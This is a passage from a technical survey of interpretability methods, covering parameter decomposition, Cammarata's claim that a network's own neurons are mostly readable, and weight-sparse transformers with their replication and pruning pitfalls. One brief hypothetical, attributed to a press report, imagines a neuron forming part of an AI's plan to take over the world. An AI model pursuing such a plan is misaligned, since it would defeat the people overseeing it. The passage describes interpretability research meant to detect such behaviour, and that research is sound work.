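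This is a good case against treating features as the ingredients of word meanings, but it matters less for someone who only wants to read them. A feature for roofing materials can have a clear label even if it isn't an ingredient of anything. Each feature's label has to be tested before it can be trusted. Neuron 221 fails such a test, while the "Texas" features passed one, though only on a single prompt. Holism also doesn't require a reader to study all $10^{14}$ pairs. Ten neighbours for each feature would make 160 million links, which is still far too many, but no worse than the list of labels.

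### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find parts that add up to the whole network. It divides the network's weights, which are the same for every input, instead of its activations. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) give the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The fact might involve many neurons in several layers, but one set of changes to the weights could remove it without affecting anything else. The parts they look for should sum to the original weights and be as simple as possible, and the network should need only a few of them for any input.

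Braun and colleagues recovered the known mechanisms of three miniature networks in this way. The method was too expensive for anything much larger, because every part was as big as the whole network. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the parts much smaller. They write each weight matrix $W$ as a sum

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{T}$$

where each part $c$ consists of two lists of numbers. The part measures how far the incoming activations point along $V_c$, then adds that amount of $U_c$ to the output. A second network estimates how much each part matters on input $x$, as a number $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1. The method then turns each part down by a random amount, but never below $g_c(x)$:

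$$W'(x) = \sum_c m_c\, U_c V_c^{T}, \qquad g_c(x) \le m_c \le 1$$

The network with these altered weights should give the same output as the original. Training also penalises large values of $g_c(x)$, to minimise the number of parts marked as necessary. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extends this approach to small transformers, the kind of network used for language. It also describes a rival method that works on gradients instead of weights.

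The random amounts prevent the method from simply inventing a new part for each input. Suppose a network has a single weight of 2, which doubles any input. A misleading decomposition could have one part equal to 2 for input A, another equal to 2 for input B, and a leftover part of −2 that counts as never needed. The parts sum to 2, as required, and each input needs only one part. But if the part for B is switched on while the network processes A, the weight becomes 4 and the output is wrong. This decomposition fails because unneeded parts must be harmless in any combination. A valid one has a single part, equal to 2, for both inputs.

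The 2026 version by Bushnaq and colleagues goes further and searches for the combination that does the most damage. Its full objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{worst}} + \beta_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} + \beta_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{few}} + \beta_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{rare}} + \beta_5 \mathcal{L}_{\text{rest}}$$

The first two terms measure how much the output changes, one under the worst combination found and the other under random combinations. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{few}}$ penalises the number of parts needed per token. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rare}}$ adds a penalty for parts that are needed often, which discourages one part from doing several unrelated jobs. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rest}}$ penalises whatever is in the original weights but missing from the parts.

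If this works, explanations of single answers can be combined. Suppose that the parts in $S_1$ explain the answer to $x_1$ and those in $S_2$ explain the answer to $x_2$. A network made from both sets should still give the right answer to each:

$$f(x_1 \mid S_1) \approx f(x_1 \mid S_1 \cup S_2), \qquad f(x_2 \mid S_2) \approx f(x_2 \mid S_1 \cup S_2)$$

Nothing guarantees this for attribution graphs, which describe a different local model for each prompt.

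### Ten thousand parts

The largest demonstration so far is on a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all of its weight matrices into parts, except the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back. They allowed 38,912 parts, but only 9,972 were used, with an average of 205 needed per token. The number used hardly changed when they allowed anywhere from half to four times as many parts. This is the paper's most encouraging result, because it suggests that the network, not the researchers, determines how many parts the explanation needs.

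The parts also cover attention, which attribution graphs largely take as given. For example, one pair of parts makes the model attend to recent tokens across several heads. Both parts are needed on more than 96% of tokens, so this is a fact about the whole network and doesn't have to be rediscovered for each prompt.

With ten-word labels, the list of 10,000 parts would run to 100,000 words, the length of an ordinary book. That is far fewer than 160 million, but most of the reduction comes from the size of the network. There are still about 50 million pairs of parts. The parts also don't make the file shorter. Each contains 1,536 to 3,840 numbers, so 10,000 of them contain 15 to 38 million, compared with 28 million in the matrices they replace.

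The decomposition is also not very accurate yet. With only the necessary parts switched on, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 8 to 12% of its training. (Gao and colleagues' figure for GPT-4 was 10%, but they had replaced only one layer.) Some combinations of the supposedly unnecessary parts can also severely disrupt the output, and a longer search finds much worse ones. The divergence from the original's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40 after 320.

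Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much of this matters. Even when the parts are right, a determined search might always find a combination that breaks the decomposition by exploiting tiny amounts of interference. They suggest requiring the decomposition to hold only for combinations that someone might actually use. They also acknowledge that their graphs show which parts influenced which others but not the functions that connect them, so nobody could calculate the model's answer from a graph alone. Until someone can describe those functions briefly, a book of 10,000 labels is closer to a list of parts than to an explanation of how the network works.

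### What each kind of sparsity is good for

Suppose a bank uses a network to decide on loans, and the network turns someone down. With per-input sparsity, the applicant could learn that the decision rested on three late payments and a recent change of address, and could correct the address if it was wrong. The explanation wouldn't show how the network would decide on the next applicant. It also couldn't establish that the network never uses, say, religion, because that is a claim about every input, including ones nobody has tried.

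A regulator who wanted that assurance would need global sparsity. It is easy to check that the apnea scorecard ignores blood type, because none of its five lines mentions it. A short account of the whole network would also let the regulator predict what the network would do with unusual applicants, which a collection of past explanations can't reliably show. But such an account might not help the applicant. If all its parts affected every decision, or if following it took as long as following the formula for perfect chess, the applicant would still have no usable reason.

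Global parts also let researchers change a behaviour everywhere at once. Bushnaq and colleagues found a part their model needed to complete emoticons, and edited its output by hand to make the model favour the letter "o", as in a surprised face. The edit worked, with some side effects on other text. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples also worked and had fewer side effects, while fine-tuning on ten examples caused more across the whole dataset. The researchers acknowledge that they chose emoticons because the model seemed to have only a few parts devoted to them.

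## Can a network's own neurons be read one by one?

Autoencoders, transcoders and parameter decomposition all divide a network into new parts because its neurons looked unreadable. The new parts don't quite reproduce the original network, and with autoencoders and transcoders, researchers also choose how many parts there are. If people could read the neurons themselves, they would avoid both problems.

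Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026, argues that a network's own neurons can mostly be read one by one. Cammarata, who works at the AI start-up Goodfire, had earlier helped establish the opposite view while at OpenAI. Although he labels the essay a "working hypothesis", it caused great excitement, and two OpenAI employees quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, thought it might be a historic moment. Interpretability researchers were mostly less enthusiastic.

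### Cats, cars and pool tables

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, a Google image-recognition model from 2014. It activates for cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020, Cammarata, Olah and others presented it as a neuron that responds to unrelated things.

Cammarata recently looked at the same images again and asked what single thing they might have in common. He decided it was a V shape, which appears in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he said this took him about five seconds, after thousands of hours studying the model.

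The V shape is a better label than "cats and cars" because it also fits images of other things. The neuron activates for the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it doesn't activate for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. On 30 October, Cammarata revised the essay to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they share the V shape. He reports that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons of this kind, each of which detects a pose that cars, dogs and other objects share.

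Cammarata retracts a second piece of evidence from 2020, a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. He and Olah had thought the network was storing the feature there for later neurons to recover. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the same structure. If no neuron recovers the feature, there is little reason to think the network was storing it.

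### Retraining the image model

Two reinterpreted examples are weak evidence about the rest of the network, but Cammarata also retrained it. When he first studied InceptionV1, he and his colleagues could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He now blames flaws in the architecture, which overloaded the later layers, and weak tools, which made the result look even worse. The retrained model has the same size and training data but uses architectural improvements that engineers have since found to help deep layers learn. Cammarata reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret.

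Cammarata then trained versions of the model over a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were the explanation, the smaller versions should have packed more unrelated things into each neuron. He found that their neurons covered broader categories instead. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for particular cars.

This is good evidence that superposition didn't cause the confusion in that layer. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have to store far more unrelated facts than a network that sorts images into categories. The miniature network in which Elhage and colleagues produced superposition also differed from an image classifier, because it had to restore each feature separately and so couldn't save room by merging similar ones.

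The car neurons also resemble the transcoder features that split when researchers allowed a longer list. So even with neurons, the number of parts depends on how many the network has room for. But developers set that limit when they build the network, so the person explaining it can't choose it.

### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts to detect things related to what it already detects, then things related to those. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is easy to follow, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

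The idea first appeared in a 2021 paper that Cammarata worked on, before he had watched neurons grow during training. He has since done so and says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. He also retrained InceptionV1 with its original, flawed architecture and followed the least readable neurons he could find. They too seemed to have spread into neighbouring territory rather than arbitrary places.

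Other neurons look mixed only because the tools are poor. A neuron for the *Titanic* was often detecting that the next word would be "boat", but it seemed to respond to several unrelated things because the tool looked only at the preceding text. Another neuron, in a frontier language model, responded mostly to "pr", but also to some scrambled-looking web addresses and some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words in them, and the Bengali also fit the pattern.

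The "pr" neuron needs only a short label because everything it detects shares one property. An accurate label for the "do it yourself" neuron has to list several things, because no single property covers them all, though the story of how the neuron grew makes the list easier to remember. Such stories risk explaining too much, since a chain of small steps can connect almost any two things, and Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns in random directions as often as in neurons. A proposed chain is convincing only if someone has seen it form during training or has tested it on new text.

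### What the audits counted

Cammarata's most quoted figures are about "poles", which are the positive and negative ends of a neuron's activity. In many current language models, including Alibaba's Qwen models, a neuron multiplies two weighted sums:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $g$ and $u$ are lists of weights, and SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged but shrinks large negative ones to nearly zero. The first sum acts as a gate. If it is 4, the activation is about 11.8 when the second sum is 3 and about −11.8 when the second sum is −3. If the first sum is −4, the activation is only about 0.2 in size for either of those second sums.

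The neuron then adds $a$ times a fixed list of numbers, $w$, to the model's activations. A strongly negative $a$ therefore pushes the activations in the opposite direction from a strongly positive one, and the two can serve different functions.

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He says results are similar for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. Hindustan Times reports a separate audit of GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model with 307,200 neurons. Cammarata examined a random sample of 500 with modern AI tools and judged that about 70% had one main meaning. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI had interpreted only 1.7% of that model's neurons.

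| Audit | What was counted | Criterion | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons | Interpretable by the project's most generous measure | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | 500 random neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Poles | One main job | About 90% |

Mowshowitz rightly warns that the 1.7% and 90% in this table measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't measure progress. The figures also describe different models. In 2023, a language model wrote a label for each neuron, and the researchers scored the label by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. The newer audits test whether a neuron or pole has one main job. A neuron can easily have one main job and still have a label that predicts its activations badly.

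Counting poles instead of neurons also raises the share rated clean. A neuron that promotes one thing at its positive end and something unrelated at its negative end would once have counted as one polysemantic neuron, but now counts as two clean poles. If 90% of poles are clean and the two ends of a neuron are independent, only 81% of neurons are clean at both ends.

The two audits are easier to compare because both examined GPT-2 XL. With 500 neurons, the sampling error is about four percentage points either way, so a rise from 1.7% to 70% is too large to be chance. But the rise reflects both better tools and an easier question, and nobody has worked out how much each contributed.

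How many meanings a neuron has also depends on whether weak activations count. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. Cammarata acknowledges all this in a note. He had removed the overall figure from the essay but put one back because early readers felt lost without it, and he asks people to treat it as a "broad pointer". In some small samples he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, judging by their strong activations.

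### One meaning, or one excuse?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. Several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it didn't make the underlying problems any easier, as Newsroom America (2026) reported in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post*.

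Cammarata answers the point about definitions by focusing on why, say, similar idioms in two languages share a neuron. He doesn't think it matters much whether they count as one thing. Researchers can study the neuron as it is if the idioms share it because they are similar, but they have to separate its meanings first if the network put them together only because they rarely occur at the same time. This answer is reasonable for someone deciding which parts to study, but less helpful to someone who wants short labels, because a neuron with five related meanings still needs a five-part label.

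Nanda's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that people may understand something about each neuron and still miss what several neurons do together. In an example from Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it activates along with a representation of socks, and people could not tell this from either label.

Cammarata expects the labels to help here too. He compares a network to a crossword, where each answer narrows down the others, and he thinks neurons in larger models are more specific and easier to recognise. Understanding a whole network might therefore be easier than looking for one vague concept, such as deception, which probably has many smaller parts. But he calls the final step of his argument, that reading the network's own parts might be most of what people need, "highly speculative".

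Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work inside, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. This contradicts the 90% figure less directly than it seems to, because someone could label nearly every neuron correctly and still not know how the neurons work together to produce an answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, replied to the essay with a parable. Mowshowitz thinks the essay made Yudkowsky slightly less pessimistic.

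### Testing the labels

Some sceptics wanted to wait for the technical paper that Cammarata had promised. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, published it on 10 November as *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, so their results don't directly check the 90% figure for Qwen3-32B.

To test how much the weak activations matter, they first removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. The same rise in loss would increase the perplexity of LLaMA-7B before pruning from 5.68 to about 5.97. The damage is small but measurable, and it supports Cammarata's decision to concentrate on strong activations.

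Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier parts of the network drive each neuron and which later parts use its output, and grouped the results into "modes", or distinct roles. Most neurons had either a single mode or one with far more effect than the others. Modes are a better criterion than whether the texts that activate a neuron seem similar, because they depend on how the network uses the neuron. The researchers also concede that some neurons really are polysemantic.

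Finally, they had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions, which they tested in three ways:

- A second model used the description to predict whether the neuron would activate in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- Where the neuron was strongly active, a model used the description to simulate its activations token by token. Putting these in place of the real ones repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, measured against the most that could be repaired.
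- A model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is the least impressive of these results, because it is easy to tell a passage about Colorado from random text. Heap and colleagues also found that descriptions of features in random networks often did well on similar tests. The simulation is better evidence because it tests whether the description captures the part of the neuron's output that the rest of the network depends on. But it covers only strong activations, and it leaves about a quarter of the repairable damage.

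Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, came to similar conclusions in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it, using the Jacobian lens to turn each neuron's output into words. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron contributes "John" both when the question is about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron mixes computer security with the Bible, but it makes the same contribution in both cases. An automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention "John".

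Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. This test is more lenient than asking whether a neuron ever has two meanings, because a neuron that contributed "John" in one sentence and "tornado" in the next would still pass.

Researchers also found that facts are spread across neurons. They usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, though most of those neurons represent something related to it. So each neuron may be readable, but a reader can't expect to find a whole fact in any one of them.

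In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tried using neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders had the same weakness when Google DeepMind compared them with linear probes, so using the network's own neurons instead doesn't remove it.

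### Small circuits made of neurons

One way to test Nanda's point about combinations is to build circuits directly out of neurons, as Arora, Wu and colleagues did in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a 2026 conference paper. They report that neurons give explanations as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. A circuit of about a hundred neurons was enough to control the model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement.

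The researchers also tried the task from the Dallas example. They found small sets of neurons that handled particular steps, such as finding the state, and they could change the model's answer by manipulating those neurons. This weakens one of the main reasons for training a transcoder, the concern that a circuit made of neurons would be too large or muddled to follow.

A circuit of a hundred neurons explains one choice, such as "is" or "are", but not everything the model computes about a sentence. Explaining all of that might take about 24,000 neurons for each token, if GPT-2 XL also needed the 7.8% of activations that Tigges and colleagues report.

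### A short entry for each part

If Cammarata is right, a network's parts have short descriptions even though the whole network doesn't. GPT-2 XL has about 1.5 billion parameters and 307,200 neurons. Labeling each neuron in ten words would take about 3 million words, which a person reading eight hours a day could finish in about 26 days.

The largest models have millions of neurons. A list for ten million neurons, with a separate label for each pole, would run to 200 million words and take more than four and a half years to read at the same pace. It would be longer than the list for the 16 million features of the GPT-4 autoencoder. But each entry would describe a part that the network really uses, and no reconstruction error would leave gaps in the explanation.

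As with features, the labels wouldn't explain how the neurons affect one another, and even GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons. Attention would also need its own entries, because the neurons in these audits don't determine which earlier words the model draws on.

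## Can a language model be trained to have small circuits?

Researchers can train a network in which most of the connections between neurons don't exist, so that they don't have to trace billions of them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly every weight is exactly zero. They found that these models perform simple tasks with circuits small enough to draw on a whiteboard.

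### Zeros from the start

Gao and colleagues limit the number of nonzero weights during training, whereas ordinary pruning removes weights from a network that has already learned to use them all. After each update, they keep the weights with the largest magnitude in every matrix and set the rest to zero. The network starts dense, and they steadily reduce the number of weights kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end.

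With so few weights, each neuron can read from and write to only a few places, so the network is less likely to spread one concept over many neurons. The researchers also keep only about a quarter of the activations at each point and set the rest to zero.

The models learn to continue Python code, using a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens. One part of each model stays dense, a table of 2,048 × 2,048 entries (about 4.2 million) that records how likely each token is to follow any given token, so that the sparse weights don't have to store this. The table is far too long to read, but each entry is easy to understand.

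Making the weights sparser shrinks the circuits but worsens the predictions. Making the network larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both. The extra zeros help because the choice of which weights are nonzero also stores information. Recording the positions of ten million nonzero weights takes about 8 bits per nonzero weight in a network of a billion weights, and about 11 bits in a network of ten billion.

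### Cutting out a circuit

To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In another, the correct token depends on whether a variable was defined earlier as a set or a string.

They then look for the smallest part of the model that can do each task. The nodes they choose from are very small. Each is a neuron or a channel, meaning one of the numbers that layers pass along or that an attention head works with. The edges are single nonzero weights. Every node $i$ gets a switch $m_i$, which is 1 if the node stays in the circuit and 0 if it doesn't:

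$$x_i' = m_i\,x_i + (1 - m_i)\,\bar{x}_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the node's activation and $\bar{x}_i$ is its average over the training text. A node outside the circuit contributes its average whatever the input, a method called mean ablation. An optimiser sets the switches to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for each node in the circuit, and the researchers take the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15. At that loss, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 86%.

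On average, the sparse models' circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those of dense models that predict Python equally well. The circuits were also necessary for the tasks. When the researchers ablated a circuit and left the rest of the model alone, the model did much worse.

A circuit that covers every prompt in a task explains more than one answer but less than the whole network.

### Closing a quotation mark

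The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and Gao and colleagues show all of them in one diagram. It works in two steps:

1. In the first layer, a "quote detector" neuron activates for either kind of opening mark. A "quote type" neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the quote detector to find the opening mark and copies the value of the quote type neuron to the end of the string. There, a positive value promotes a double mark and a negative value a single one.

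Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that the quote detector gives the opening mark a score of 5 and each of 20 other tokens a score of 0. Attention turns scores into proportions using exponentials, so the opening mark gets $e^5/(e^5+20)$, or 88%, of the attention. The head multiplies the quote type, which is +1 or −1, by this proportion and copies the result, 0.88 or −0.88, to the end of the string. This explains how the model finds the mark, a step that attribution graphs leave out.

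The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of this circuit have only 41 edges connecting them to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. Because the total is so small, Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could understand the circuit without having the task in mind. But the other 32 edges might matter on other inputs, and the researchers found that only some of the circuit's nodes have exactly one meaning across all the training text.

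### Miscounting brackets

A more complex task is to close a list in Python with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. The model has a channel that detects opening brackets. An attention head averages this channel over all the tokens so far:

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} b_t$$

In this simplified version, $b_t$ is 1 if token $t$ is an opening bracket and 0 otherwise. Another head in a later layer promotes two closing brackets if $d$ exceeds a threshold.

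The circuit averages opening brackets over the tokens instead of counting them, so the model should make particular mistakes. Suppose it closes a list with two brackets when the average is above 0.15 and with one when it is below. A nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly uses two. If the list grows to 20 tokens, the average falls to 0.1 and the model should wrongly use one. A flat list with one opening bracket in ten tokens has an average of 0.1, so the model correctly uses one. If a two-token comment containing an unmatched opening bracket comes before the list, the average rises to 2/12, or about 0.17, and the model should wrongly use two.

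Gao and colleagues found both mistakes. The full, unpruned model made errors on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is much better evidence for the circuit than a low loss after pruning, because the researchers predicted the mistakes from the circuit before looking for them.

The bracket circuit is much harder to separate from the rest of the network. A simplified diagram shows 7 nodes and 4 edges, but the circuit's six channels have 283 edges to other parts of the network. The diagram also omits 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues think it would be difficult to trace this circuit without starting from the task. They think the same may be true of the circuit that tracks a variable's type, which uses seven channels with 100 edges in total.

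The researchers interpreted only these three circuits by hand, choosing them because they looked simple. They spent about a day on each, which included removing leftover nodes and, in the bracket circuit, merging parts that seemed redundant. Understanding a whole model this way would require doing the same for every task it can perform, including tasks nobody has thought of.

### The price of zeros

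Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power to train and run than dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors get their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights break up those blocks. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second in the units designed for such blocks, but only about 60 trillion in its other units. Gao and colleagues expect some improvement, but they think sparse models of this kind can never be as efficient as dense ones.

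*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that it was hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The abstract still gave this limit when the paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

leogao (2025), the paper's first author, accepts in a forum post also called *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that developers will probably never train their leading models this way. The main aim is to train a moderate-sized model, perhaps at the level of GPT-3 from 2020, that people can interpret completely. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked in reply how the method would handle larger circuits, such as those for a model's goals and principles, which presumably involve many more than two neurons.

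Nobody knows yet. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that large parts of even its small models remain uninterpreted. It adds that circuits for complex behaviour would be extremely large even on optimistic assumptions, and that people might need AI systems to make sense of them. On pessimistic assumptions, it says, capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". The paper's 20 tasks can't settle the question, because they all have short rules that any programmer could state.

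### Bridges to ordinary models

Because sparse models take so much compute, Gao and colleagues also tried using one to explain an existing dense model. They trained the sparse model alongside the dense one, with a *bridge* before each attention step and each block of neurons. An encoder in each bridge converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder converts them back.

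In training, the bridges must translate accurately, and a computation that crosses a bridge from one model to the other partway through must still match the dense model's usual predictions. This pushes the two models to do corresponding work at each layer. A bridge resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that a second network with few connections must also be able to use the features it finds.

The researchers tested the bridges on a dense model with four layers. They gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they found the channel that represents the type of quotation mark and changed its value from double to single. Carrying this change across the bridge made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In another test, they made the dense model treat a line that began with "return" more like one that began with "while",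 which should end in a colon. This raised the probability of a colon, but less steeply.

These results are preliminary. They show that a channel in the sparse model corresponds to something in the dense model, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit. Using the bridges is also still expensive, because it requires training a sparse model about as capable as the dense one. Gao and colleagues suggest saving money by covering only a narrow range of important behaviour, such as deception or refusals.

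### A circuit for nonsense

In 2026, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme repeated the experiment with models trained on simple English stories. The main result mostly held up. On two of three tasks, sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model, and the circuits looked interpretable. On the third task, deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits.

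The replication also tested whether the pruning method finds circuits that the model uses. In one task, the model reads a name and an action, then has to continue with "he" or "she". The researcher changed the correct answers to nonsense, so that a male name required "is" and a female name required "when". No model would have learned a circuit for this, but pruning still found one with about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The real task needed only around 10 nodes, so the nonsense task was harder. But if pruning can find a circuit for an ability the model doesn't have, it can also find the wrong circuit for an ability the model does have.

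Some nodes also changed roles after pruning. One was negative for female names in the pruned model but positive for male names in the original. Another distinguished questions from statements only in the pruned model. In the circuit for "he" and "she", an attention head that attended strongly to the name in the original model attended evenly to the text after pruning.

The clearest failure involved sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him", referring to Leo. Every sentence used for pruning had one male and one female person, so a circuit could succeed by checking Leo's gender or by choosing the opposite of Mia's. These rules give different answers if Peter replaces Mia. When both people had the same gender, the full model gave the correct word a probability of 81% on average, so it can't have relied on choosing the opposite gender. But pruning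 from 100 different random starting points often found only that rule.

Pruning can go wrong like this because it searches an enormous number of combinations for one that gives the right answers. It might, for example, remove several important nodes whose effects cancel out. The model also rescales the activations just before the output. Removing nodes makes the activations smaller, so the rescaling amplifies whatever is left, and a few nodes can do what originally took many. When the researcher fixed the rescaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger. The change made them work better on new sentences in one model but worse in another.

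Unlike the original, the replication set ablated nodes to zero instead of their averages. This gave smaller circuits, but the researcher later thought that using averages might have been more faithful, even though the circuits would then need about 100 nodes just to choose between "he" and "she". Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that mean ablation is an imperfect test of faithfulness. A possible remedy is to ablate the nodes outside a circuit in random or worst-case combinations, as in parameter decomposition.

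The replication's author faulted the pruning method, not sparse training. The sparse models may still contain small, readable circuits that a better method would find. The criticism weakens Gao and colleagues' claim of a 16-fold difference, which depends entirely on the circuits found by pruning, but it has little effect on their bracket circuit, which correctly predicted mistakes in an unpruned model.

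### Reading one weight at a time

Another way to avoid the problem is to interpret the weights directly, without looking for circuits. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to describe when individual weights matter, across all the text a model was trained on. They removed one weight and recorded which predictions changed most. They then gave those places in the text to a language model, which wrote a short program meant to recognise them, such as "the token is *import* or *from*".

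They then test the description in both directions. If $L_0$ is the model's normal loss, $L_{\text{off}}$ is the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ is the loss when the weight works only where description $f$ applies, then

$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_{\text{off}} - L_0}$$

The same formula gives a second score, the opposite score, when the weight is on only where $f$ does *not* apply. Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If switching it back on only at "import" and "from" leaves a rise of 0.0001, the recovery is 0.9. If switching it back on everywhere else leaves a rise of 0.0009, the opposite score is 0.1. A description passes if the recovery is at least 0.75 and the opposite score is at most 0.25. It must also apply to no more than half of the text, so "every token" can't pass.

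A description might fit the text it came from by luck, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim checked it on new text. They repeated the check on ten more pieces of text and counted a weight only if its average score clearly passed.

| Model | Nonzero weights that pass one check | Nonzero weights that pass repeated checks |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| The replication's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
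| The replication's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The ICML 2026 abstract of *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* reports the range from the single check, 17 to 35% for the sparse models. The repeated checks lower all the figures but make the contrast with the dense models much stronger. Changing which language model writes the descriptions shifts the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the four models always come in the same order. The comparison is therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

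One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model activates mostly on numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Each weight has its own description, and there are separate weights for numbers with one, two and three digits. "Detects numbers" is a fair label for the neuron, but it omits the small set of partial rules that the neuron combines.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge that describing when a weight matters doesn't explain what it does. About 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model have no description that passes the repeated checks. Some of these weights may have a meaning that the programs can't express, since most of the programs check only the current token and its neighbours. The researchers also count every zero weight as interpretable, which allows them to say that the great majority of parameters have explanations. Adding unused weights to a model would increase that share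 without making the model any easier to understand.

### Few active neurons instead of few weights

A network can also have ordinary dense weights but use very few neurons at a time. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained such a network on short children's stories. It has five layers with 8,192 neurons each, and a TopK rule keeps only the eight most active neurons in each layer for each token, so the network uses at most 40 of its 40,960 neurons at a time. A person could read ten-word labels for all 40,960 in three or four working days.

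The neurons seem fairly easy to label. A language model described 100 of them and then used each description to predict whether the neuron would activate in new passages. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense network that predicts text equally well and 50% for guessing. Heap and colleagues' results with random networks give reason not to rely on this kind of score alone, but the neurons also look clear on inspection. One activates when a character in a story learns a lesson, and another on loud noises.

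Single predictions also have short explanations. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the network predicts "eat" with a probability of 98%, and 11 neurons are enough to reproduce 95% of that probability. Across 16 prompts, the median number of neurons needed was 12, though for one prompt even 50 weren't enough.

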